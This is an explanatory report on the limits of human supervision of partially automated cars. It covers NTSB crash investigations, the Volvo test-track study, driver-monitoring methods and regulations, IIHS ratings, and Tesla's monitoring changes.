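She had switched to hands-free mode only 86 seconds earlier. An alert prompted her to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash, and the car recorded her as doing so for the last five seconds. But a photograph taken by the car's camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone look at a phone in that position in a similar car, the system classed that person as looking through the windscreen.

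The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, compared with a legal limit of 0.08. It attributed the crash to alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and to distraction caused by her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise operate so far above the speed limit also contributed.

Because of the bend in the road, she could see the Hyundai for about five seconds at 71 mph, which left about three seconds to start braking hard. At 45 mph, she would have had six to seven seconds to start braking hard. She may have had less time in both cases, because a car in front of her swerved round the Hyundai and could have hidden it until then.

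#### What the crashes reveal about attention

Long monitoring does not explain the lapse in either case. The San Antonio driver had been on the road for about half an hour and had switched between manual and automated driving several times. The Philadelphia driver's last hands-free stretch lasted less than a minute and a half. Learned trust fits the San Antonio crash well, since the driver was an experienced owner who went back to his screen within seconds of a warning.

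The evidence that the driver trusted the system is weaker in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB could not interview her or find out how well she knew the system, and it inferred overreliance from the earlier warning and the way she held her phone. A drunk driver holding a phone might have hit the Hyundai even without the automation. The automation may still have contributed, because it kept the car in its lane at a steady speed while she looked at something else.

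Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the second a month later from the investigators. The NTSB cannot impose changes, but it recommended that NHTSA require Level 2 cars to notify their makers of serious crashes and to record more data about the automation. It also asked for driver monitoring that adds up short glances, recognises a phone held in front of the road and warns sooner. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring in the same ways, keep emergency braking switched on during BlueCruise and limit speeding. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on maximum speeds and on designs that keep drivers engaged, and repeated an earlier call for new cars to detect alcohol impairment.

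### When drivers do stay attentive

How often the software makes mistakes probably matters most to drivers' attention. For *(Mis-)use of Standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users. People described becoming complacent with Autopilot on highways, and some let their minds wander or even fell asleep. But with the early test version of Full Self-Driving, which also drove in cities, they described feeling stressed and staying constantly ready to intervene because the car might do something dangerous at any moment.

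*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), which reanalyses the same interviews, quotes Tesla's warning to these testers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Tesla had also selected the testers partly by their safety scores, and the researchers recruited them mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts. The interviews show that the same kind of driver can be relaxed with one system and tense with another, but not how common either state is among today's owners.

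People also often miss rare hazards in the laboratory. NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which hazards appeared in only 1 per cent of brief road scenes, and participants missed 57 per cent of the hazards, including sudden and obvious ones. A driver who keeps watching the road has much longer to notice a hazard than these participants did, but a driver who glances up from a screen for 0.4 seconds does not.

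Road type matters partly because it affects how often the software fails. A city street also gives the driver more to look at and more reasons to expect trouble than a quiet motorway at night. Drivers are therefore likely to be least attentive on roads like the one in San Antonio, where a stationary vehicle is unexpected and hard for the software to detect. City driving will keep people alert only while the software still makes visible mistakes there, and developers are working to remove those mistakes.

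How experience changes a driver's attention depends on how often the car fails. Owners whose car regularly fails at the same motorway exit learn to watch there, as the drivers in the MIT study seem to have done. If the car handles every stretch of a commute for six months, they learn that watching is unnecessary, which is true until the day the software makes an error. The four-week trials suggest that most of this learning happens quickly. No published field study seems to have followed the same drivers for years as their software improved.

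Time at the wheel seems to matter less than any of these. The attention of Mackworth's watchers declined mostly within the first hour, and regular breaks prevented the decline, but a break does not make an owner trust the car less. A limit on continuous use would help with fatigue but would probably have made no difference in either of the Ford crashes.

A carmaker can keep drivers involved by leaving them some of the steering. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs and colleagues on systems that let the driver and the software steer together. The software yields to a light touch on the wheel and holds the centre of the lane less precisely, so the driver can feel that it is imperfect and pays more attention. This works only while the driver's hands are on the wheel, and the carmaker has to sell a car that steers visibly worse than it could.

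## Drivers who watch the road and still fail to correct an error

In the miss-rate formula, W is the share of errors that an attentive driver has time to correct but ignores or responds to with the wrong action. W was 1 per cent in the earlier illustration. When Volvo tested this on a track, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object in their lane, most of them while looking straight ahead.

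### The Volvo test-track experiment

Victor, Tivesten and four colleagues at Volvo Cars describe the test in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, published in the journal Human Factors in 2018. They recruited 106 Volvo employees who had driven at least 5,000 km in the previous year and did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track. Special software steered the car and kept it a constant distance behind a robot-controlled car, mostly at 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The participants had to supervise the software and could override it at any time by steering or braking. Two researchers rode along, one as a backup safety driver.

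Participants experienced 30 minutes of highly reliable driving before the car in front swerved round an object in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. They could have seen the object from a bend 14 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it again. Once that car moved aside, about three seconds remained before impact.

The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, the car braked by itself, so none of the 30 drivers could crash. They had only brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road, and one was asleep when the car reached the object.

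In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver, though it did remind drivers to watch the road if they looked away for too long. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the system's limits and their duty to intervene. The 60 drivers in the third had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days earlier. The training covered a case where the car fails to detect an obstacle and the driver has to brake or steer. Half of these 60 drivers also received a reminder whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

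| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 19 to 39 per cent. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though groups of 15 were too small to detect anything but a very large effect. The reminders did change where drivers looked and what they did with their hands. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on groups were holding the wheel in the seconds before impact.

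About one in five of the 76 drivers (15) watched the road for the whole of the last five seconds and still hit the object. Victor and colleagues slightly overstate their data when they report that the drivers crashed with their eyes on the object. In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away at least once in those five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash, so inattention may have contributed to a few of the crashes.

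If drivers missed 28 per cent of all dangerous errors, the software would have to make no more than one such error every 240,000 km to match human drivers on police-reported crashes. But the experiment measured responses to only one kind of surprise, after half an hour of good driving, so the miss rate for more familiar errors may be much lower.

### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. A person driving by hand knows that the car will hit an obstacle unless they brake or steer. A supervisor also has to predict what the software will do, and waiting to find out uses up the time they have to react.

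The interviews support this account. One driver had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go round the bag. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Across the second and third experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. The drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so some who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing.

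Lack of time could explain some of the crashes. At 70 km/h, a driver braking at 8 m/s² had to start within about 1.8 seconds of the car in front moving aside. Zhang and colleagues' model gives an average response time at least that long for an attentive Level 2 driver. A driver who steered round the object had slightly longer. But lack of time cannot explain why six of the 16 drivers did nothing when the car slowly drifted into the next lane halfway through the second experiment, since the car took 8 to 18 seconds to steer back.

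Some drivers may also have looked at the object without noticing it. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not seen it until the car in front moved aside, although video showed them looking towards it earlier. In a follow-up paper, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson found that drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road less or if their gaze stayed unusually concentrated on its centre. A concentrated gaze may be a sign that the driver is thinking about something else.

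The artificial setting probably raised the crash rate. Participants worked for the company that made the car, had a backup driver with them, and believed they were evaluating "autonomous driving". Some said afterwards that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. But in the BMW study on a real highway, all 18 drivers corrected their car's drift. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether ordinary traffic would produce similar results. They also had no group driving by hand, so nobody knows how many people would have hit the bag without automation.

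In a later simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation on than when driving manually, by which point they were closer to a collision. The study found only one isolated difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, and it may have been due to chance. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come after they had looked.

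Expectations also matter on public roads. Novakazi reports a study in which 16 people used what they took to be Level 2 and Level 3 systems on a public highway. They missed necessary actions, took wrong ones, and confused the two modes. These errors occurred with both displays tested, and people's preconceptions about the automation were a major cause. The study supports Victor and colleagues' explanation but not their 28 per cent figure, which is a poor guide to how often car owners would fail.

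### Displays that show what the car intends to do

If drivers wrongly expect the car to act, a display of its planned actions might correct that expectation. A driver approaching the rubbish bag could have seen the car's planned path drawn on the windscreen, running straight through the bag. The driver could compare the plan with the road, so the software would not need to detect its own error.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 48 drivers in a simulator. One group of 12 had no display. A second saw coloured boxes around the objects the software had detected, a third saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a fourth saw both. Each driver faced six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. When the software failed, the displays showed the hazard without a box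 or the planned path running into it.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed, or about 85 per cent. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. It had an indirect effect, since drivers with any of the displays rated their awareness of the situation higher, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. But they gave the ratings after each event, when they knew how it had ended. The paper is also inconsistent about awareness at night, which the results section reports as lower than by day and the discussion section reports as higher.

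The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the display. Wang and colleagues calculated that it had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also cite earlier work in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved takeovers after silent failures.

Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as a success if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way. The experiment then skipped the rest of the event, so a successful takeover was not necessarily an avoided crash. Drivers took over with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop and covers that distance in 0.9 seconds if it doesn't brake, so many of these drivers might have had almost no margin.

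Showing the planned path could also make supervision worse, because it raised drivers' trust by about 16 points, or 21 when combined with the boxes, on a scale where the average rating was 46. The boxes alone did not raise trust significantly, and they produced the highest ratings of awareness. A driver who sees a sensible green line every day for months may stop checking it. The drivers in this study had little opportunity to become complacent, because they had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then experienced six more.

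Drivers can also learn through the steering wheel what the software is about to do. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people repeatedly overtake slower traffic in a virtual-reality simulator at a fixed 50 km/h. Each drove four trials with shared control, in which human and software both applied force to the wheel continuously, and four with traded control, in which the software gave way completely once the driver pushed hard enough. In all of these trials, the software silently steered towards a motorcyclist.

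Participants reacted significantly faster with shared control and kept a larger time margin to the motorcyclist. The researchers identified the start of a response differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time. They had also told participants that the software might cause collisions, and treat their results as preliminary.

George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with higher ratings of control among drivers, the opposite of what they had expected. A developer who asks customers whether they feel in control of the car may therefore get a reassuring answer from people who respond late.

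These designs solve at most part of the problem. A path display can help a driver who has seen the bag and is wondering whether the car will avoid it. It helps less if the driver has not noticed the bag, and not at all if the driver assumes that the displayed line will bend in time. Shared steering keeps drivers physically involved, but it does not warn them that the car is about to run a red light. Neither study tested people who had used good software for months without seeing it fail.

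### Interventions that cause harm

The miss-rate formula leaves out the crashes that supervisors cause by intervening when the software was driving correctly. Including them adds a second term:

**harmful events per km = dangerous errors per km × miss rate + harmful interventions per km**

Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 km and the supervisor misses one in 100. The result is one harmful event per million km. If the supervisor also intervenes needlessly every 100 km, and one in 10,000 of those interventions causes a crash, the rate doubles to two per million km.

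Drivers sometimes switch the automation off by accident. Users of supervised systems described doing this in interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, and one found it hard to avoid when moving the wheel so that the car would detect their hands. A driver who does not notice the change may think the software is still steering.

Other interventions are needed, but drivers make them incorrectly, as with the overcorrections in the BMW study. In Volvo's first experiment, the researchers asked the participant who had been asleep to press the brake, and the participant pressed the accelerator instead. The car had already stopped, so the mistake did no harm.

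### The crash at Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator pedal. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

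Fortune (2026) reported that the driver, a 44-year-old man, told police the self-driving software was on. The criminal complaint against him contains several versions of what he remembered, according to Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*. He first told investigators his last memory was using the system on a highway. He told paramedics he remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and told medical staff he had "passed out". Hospital tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs.

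Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. They allege that the software had signalled and begun to turn left towards his next food delivery when he pressed the accelerator and the car went straight on. He then allegedly held the pedal fully down for about six seconds, and he did not touch the brake in the final minute. Inspectors found no mechanical failure or stuck pedal. His phone contained earlier searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid", which investigators interpret as a sign that he overrode the system on purpose.

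The woman's family has sued Tesla and the driver. According to Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026), the family alleges that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated unintentionally. The pedal data are evidence against unintentional acceleration. No court is known to have ruled on the charge or the lawsuit.

The data recovered from the car show that the accelerator was fully down, but not why. The driver may have wanted to go faster, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, although the medical tests do not support that last explanation. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA is investigating separately.

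It is also unclear whether the driver or the software was steering, and NTSB's preliminary report does not settle the question. An investigator wrote in the complaint that pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed while the software continues to steer. As the car sped up, the steering wheel went from turned left to straight. The software may have abandoned a turn that the car was now going too fast to make, or the driver may have straightened the wheel himself.

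If the prosecutors are right, the software was making an ordinary turn and the supervisor caused the crash. The case would then show that a driver's ability to take over can add to the danger as well as reduce it. One case does not show that supervision makes these mistakes more common, since people also press the wrong pedal or drive recklessly in ordinary cars.

A developer cannot remove that danger by letting the software reject interventions it classifies as wrong, because in a silent failure it would reject the correction that the safety argument depends on. A driver who is able to overrule every mistake will therefore also be able to overrule correct decisions.

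A developer could, however, limit how far the driver can exceed the speed limit while the software is steering, and leave the brake unrestricted. Correcting a dangerous error usually requires braking or steering, and hardly ever requires holding the accelerator down for six seconds on a residential street. The restriction would occasionally do harm, for instance if the car's map had the wrong speed limit and the driver needed to accelerate out of danger.

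According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla plans a collision-avoidance feature that can intervene even while the driver is in manual control. The feature might prevent some crashes caused by human mistakes, but if it misjudges the road, it could also steer against a driver who is right.

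## Driver monitoring: how it works and how well it keeps drivers attentive

Driver monitoring uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, and warns the driver or restricts the system if not. It is a developer's main tool for reducing A, the share of dangerous errors that occur while the supervisor is inattentive. The sensors detect only indirect signs of attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointed at the road, and a driver can often show these signs without paying attention.

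### What each method measures and how drivers defeat it

The oldest method measures torque, the twisting force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel. It is cheap, because power steering already needs a torque sensor, but it doesn't show where the driver is looking. It also misses hands that rest too lightly. In the month-long trial with 14 Tesla drivers, about half of the reminders came when a hand was already on the wheel. In some cars, a weight on the wheel is enough to fool the system, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

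China's market regulator concluded in August 2026 that steering-wheel torque could not show whether a Tesla driver was watching the road. According to Gulf News' *Tesla's China recall*, Tesla is recalling 2.74 million cars built in China and will add cabin-camera monitoring through a software update.

Touch sensing uses electrodes in the rim of the wheel to detect the electrical effect of a hand. It picks up a light touch that a torque sensor would miss, so it produces fewer false reminders. A simple weight does not fool it, but a conductive object fixed to the rim might. Like torque sensing, it cannot distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who has one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other.

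A camera in the cabin estimates the driver's head pose, which is the direction the face is pointing. This works even when sunglasses hide the eyes, but it doesn't detect a driver who reads a phone by lowering only the eyes. Some Chinese car owners put plastic doll heads near the rear-view mirror to give the camera a face that always looks forward. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that owners have also used photographs of themselves.

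Gaze tracking locates the pupils, often using infrared light, and calculates which part of the car or road the driver is looking at. Of these methods, it comes closest to measuring what a supervisor has to do. It can still mistake looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen for looking at the road, as it did in the investigators' reconstruction of the Philadelphia crash. Some owners wear sunglasses that hide their eyes from the camera, and Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* describes others draping a folded banknote over the lens. Online shops sell devices for the same purpose. Carmakers can treat a blocked camera as a sign of inattention.

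Monitoring systems estimate drowsiness from long or frequent eye closures, or from the drifting and late corrections typical of a tired person's steering. The steering signs are unavailable when the software steers, so the system must then rely mainly on the driver's eyes and face, and sunglasses can hide the eyes. A driver may also be too tired to supervise well some time before their eyes begin to close.

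None of these methods can detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in UN Regulation 171 that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

### From the first warning to a controlled stop

UN Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it limits how long the car may wait before giving each warning. The table shows the sequence of warnings for a driver who looks away and does not look back.

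| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road, normally with a visual signal and a sound or vibration | 167 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more intensely, always with a sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering immediately | 433 m |
| 18 s | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop | 600 m |

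The sequence for hands is slower. The first request comes after 5 seconds without a hand on the wheel, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A stronger request follows within 10 seconds, and the car must begin to stop within another 10. If the car can change lanes on its own or with the driver's confirmation, it must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane while stopping on a highway. After the second such stop, if not sooner, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

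These times are much shorter than in the older UN Regulation 79, which checked only the hands and, as Mütze explains, let a driver go a full minute without holding the wheel before the system switched off. Mütze argued that the five seconds allowed for looking away were still too long. He wanted two seconds, because a study of everyday driving found that longer glances at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The European Union's general distraction rules require a warning after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, although they cover only long looks towards the lap or feet. UNECE kept the five seconds but adopted ETSC's proposal to count looking at the dashboard as looking away.

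The earlier example of approaching a stationary vehicle at 120 km/h shows how much the limit matters. The driver has 2.7 seconds to start braking and needs an average of 1.8, so he or she must look up within 0.9 seconds of the error becoming visible. If the driver looks away for five seconds, an error that becomes visible in the first 4.1 seconds will go uncorrected. In a two-second glance, this dangerous time is 1.1 seconds. Limiting glances to two seconds instead of five would therefore cut the dangerous time per glance by 73 per cent. Even if drivers looked away more often, so that their total time looking away stayed the same, the total dangerous time would still fall by about a third.

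A driver can also stay within the limits by glancing up. Under the UNECE regulation, a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds can be enough for a driver to count as attentive again. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at his screen would have triggered the five-second warning. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, for example by demanding a longer look at the road, but it leaves the details to them.

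Later UNECE amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as adopted, let some systems skip the requests to hold the wheel. In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed further amendments that would strengthen the monitoring rules and let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways. Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that the additions would bring Level 2 too close to full automation.

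China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The report mentions no evaluation of whether the existing monitoring rules keep drivers attentive.

### What drivers learn from warnings

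Warnings make people look up or touch the wheel, but the evidence that they keep people attentive afterwards is weak. In the Tesla trial, fewer reminders escalated after the first week because the drivers had learned to satisfy a monitor that checked only for a hand on the wheel. A manufacturer that looked only at its warning log would have mistaken this for improved attention.

A gaze monitor is harder to satisfy in this way, because the driver has to look towards the road to stop the warning. But the San Antonio driver's car had a gaze monitor, and he was looking at his screen again three seconds after its last warning.

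Volvo's test-track experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison. In its final part, 30 drivers received reminders both to watch the road and to hold the wheel, and nine of them hit the object. Another 30 received only reminders to watch the road, and seven of them hit it. These groups are too small to show whether the extra reminder helped or harmed. The experiment also had no comparable group without reminders to watch the road, so it cannot show how many crashes those reminders prevented.

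No published trial seems to have given ordinary owners different gaze warnings for several months and compared how many software errors they missed. A carmaker could run such a trial by varying the warning times through software updates and comparing near-crashes. If earlier warnings substantially reduced near-crashes and the benefit lasted, driver monitoring would deserve much more weight in the safety argument than it does now.

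### The Insurance Institute's ratings

IIHS also tests the monitors. Its engineers cover the camera lens, hide the driver's face, look down and take their hands off the wheel. When testing hands-free systems, they also hold a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS expects two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual signal, within 10 seconds of the driver becoming inattentive. A third kind or an emergency slowdown should come before 20 seconds, and the car should in any case be slowing down within 35. These limits are more lenient than those in UN Regulation 171.

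IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The overall ratings cover more than driver monitoring, including whether the system works with seat belts unfastened.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
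| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

When the test driver looked away with the foam block in both hands, Lexus Teammate began its alerts after 4 seconds and started slowing the car after 16. Seven systems gave no combined alert within the first 15 seconds. The BMW system did not react when its camera lens was covered or the driver's face was hidden, and the Mercedes-Benz had no camera watching the driver. The Tesla ratings describe software from before December 2023, when Tesla strengthened its warnings. They are still the latest available, because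 IIHS's published table listed the same 14 systems in January 2026.

Ford's two systems had the best driver monitoring of the 14. BlueCruise also received the top rating for its reminders, yet it was in use during both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, which happened in the three weeks before IIHS published the ratings. The only monitoring weakness IIHS noted in the Ford systems was that they did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else, and the Philadelphia driver was probably holding a phone.

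The two crashes show that a monitor can score well in tests and still let a driver miss a vehicle that was in view for several seconds. IIHS rates how the car responds to a test driver who looks away on purpose, not how owners behave after months of warnings. Nobody knows how many other crashes Ford's monitoring prevented, so these two do not show that it was useless.

### The December 2023 recall and the inquiry that followed

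In December 2023, after NHTSA had investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there. The recall's software update added warnings to keep drivers engaged. In its analysis, published in April 2024 and quoted by MotorBiscuit, NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" that combined a weak driver engagement system with an Autopilot that operated permissively.

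That same month, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Cars with the update had still crashed. This does not prove that the update failed, because even a good monitor would not prevent every crash. To find out, NHTSA would have to compare how often inattentive drivers crashed before and after the update, for the same amount of Autopilot use on similar roads.

No outcome of that inquiry is publicly known. In September 2026, Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about Tesla's driver monitoring. In *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026), he cites the conclusion behind the 2023 recall but no later finding, and asks what NHTSA now thinks of the cabin camera. The agency's open engineering analysis of Full Self-Driving concerns reduced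 visibility, so it may not answer his question.

### Looser reminders in the United States, stricter ones in Europe

Tesla has since become more lenient with inattentive drivers in America and stricter in Europe. Its American cars give a driver a strike for repeated inattention, and five strikes (three in cars without a cabin camera) suspend Full Self-Driving for a week. A strike used to expire after seven days without another. Tesla cut that to three and a half days in September 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla makes big change to Full Self-Driving doghouse that drivers will like*. A driver who earns a strike every four days would have reached five strikes after 16 days under the old rule, but now never has more than one at a time.

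Tesla announced in August 2025 that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". At about the same time, its cars began suggesting Full Self-Driving to tired drivers with the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla objecting that this could encourage people to use the system when they were unable to supervise it. She also asked whether Tesla stood by its manuals, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

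According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, Musk said at a shareholder meeting in November 2025 that within a month or two Tesla would in effect allow drivers to text. A month later, an owner asked whether the current version allowed texting, and Musk replied in a post that it depended on the road situation. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the post. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states, and under Tesla's own terms the driver is still responsible for the car.

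One can reasonably argue for fewer reminders, because many of the old ones were false alarms and drivers learn to ignore a monitor that is often wrong. Tesla has also improved its gaze detection, so it may be able to warn less often without missing more inattention. These reasons do not apply to texting, because a driver who reads a message is not watching the road, however accurate the camera is. If the car allows texting only when it detects light traffic, that permission depends on the same software the driver is supposed to check. A car that has failed to detect a stationary vehicle may treat the road as clear and allow the driver to text as it approaches.

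On 16 November 2026, RDW approved a stricter update to what Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to Playtech.ro's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. The car warns inattentive drivers earlier, and it can immediately record a full violation if the driver looks away while it carries out a manoeuvre. Drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h where such speeds are legal, though most European countries prohibit them. They must also confirm any set speed higher than the limit the car displays.

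The stricter treatment of manoeuvres looks like the most useful change, because a driver has little time to correct a bad lane change or turn. RDW reported that its track and public-road tests found no adverse effects, but that does not show that drivers pay more attention. It has also added measures against misuse but has not disclosed them.

RDW has relied heavily on monitoring to justify Tesla's system. In a statement quoted in *Dutch authorities have officially approved Tesla's FSD self-driving tech*, it said that continuous strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the safety council ETSC asked for evidence on how the car judges whether a driver's hands are available, how reliably it detects a held phone, and how much hands-free driving slows drivers' reactions.

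The two versions could help answer such questions, because similar cars with the same kind of camera now apply different rules. Tesla could compare how often drivers look away for more than two seconds on European and American motorways. Differences in roads, law and drivers would complicate the comparison, but a large gap that appeared just after an update would be hard to explain except by the different rules.

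### Videos of sleeping drivers

Krishnamoorthi's letter followed an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos, 17 of them posted in 2026, that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas. Popa describes the same 43 drivers more cautiously, as "asleep or otherwise distracted", and adds that California police had issued 13 citations. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives, and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away".

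If even a few of the videos are genuine, Tesla's monitoring does not always keep a driver awake or stop the car promptly when the driver falls asleep. The longer clips are the most informative, because IIHS expects a car to start slowing within 35 seconds of the driver becoming inattentive. If a clip shows a driver asleep for an unbroken minute at a steady speed, the monitor had failed, the driver had defeated it, or its limits were much looser than the IIHS limit. The owner's remark is direct evidence of learned trust, though from only one person.

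The videos cannot show how common sleeping is. Tesla owners have driven billions of miles with the system, and people tend to post striking clips, so forty-three cases could be nearly all of them or a tiny fraction. People outside the car often cannot tell whether the driver is asleep, ill or pretending, and some owners film themselves misusing the system to attract attention. Carscoops could not establish whether one sleeping driver was using Full Self-Driving or the older Autopilot, which have different safeguards. The clips also do not show how many drivers the monitor woke in time.

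Counting severe warnings per million miles and checking a sample of the cabin video by hand would provide far better evidence, but would still miss drivers who had fooled the camera.

### The part of the miss rate that monitoring can reduce

Monitoring can reduce the part of A that comes from long lapses, such as sleeping, texting or turning round to reach the back seat. In the earlier illustration, A was 5 per cent, T was 2 per cent and W was 1 per cent, for a miss rate of 7.8 per cent. Suppose long lapses account for 3 of the 5 percentage points in A, and a monitor prevents four-fifths of those misses. A then falls to 2.6 per cent and the miss rate to 5.5 per cent. The software could make a dangerous error every 47,000 km, instead of every 67,000 km, and the car would still match human drivers on police-reported crashes. This gain is worthwhile, but it does not make up for software that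 errs every 1,000 km.

The rest of A is harder to reduce. A monitor that warned sooner could catch more short glances away from the road, but it would also interrupt drivers who were checking a mirror or reading a sign, and they might start to ignore it. Current cameras cannot detect when a driver's mind wanders.

Monitoring has little effect on T, because those errors leave too little time for even a driver watching the road to react. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel can save a few tenths of a second when they have to swerve, and regulators give up that advantage when they allow hands-free driving.

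Driver monitoring has even less effect on W, the share of errors that an attentive driver ignores or handles wrongly. Fifteen of the Volvo drivers hit the object while watching the road, and a perfectly accurate gaze tracker would have classed them all as attentive.

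## Paid safety drivers in test fleets

A company has far more control over its own safety drivers than over the people who buy its cars, so human supervision should be more likely to make imperfect software safe in a test fleet than anywhere else.

### Choosing, training and overseeing safety drivers

The main guidance for road tests is SAE J3018. When SAE International (2015) first issued it, there were no safety guidelines for testing automated prototypes on public roads. The current version, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), covers prototypes of Levels 3 to 5 with a test driver in the car, but not remote driving.

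The 2020 revision drew on *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. AVSC divides a safety driver's preparation into five stages: selection, basic driver training, training on the automated system, first drives on public roads, and periodic re-evaluation.

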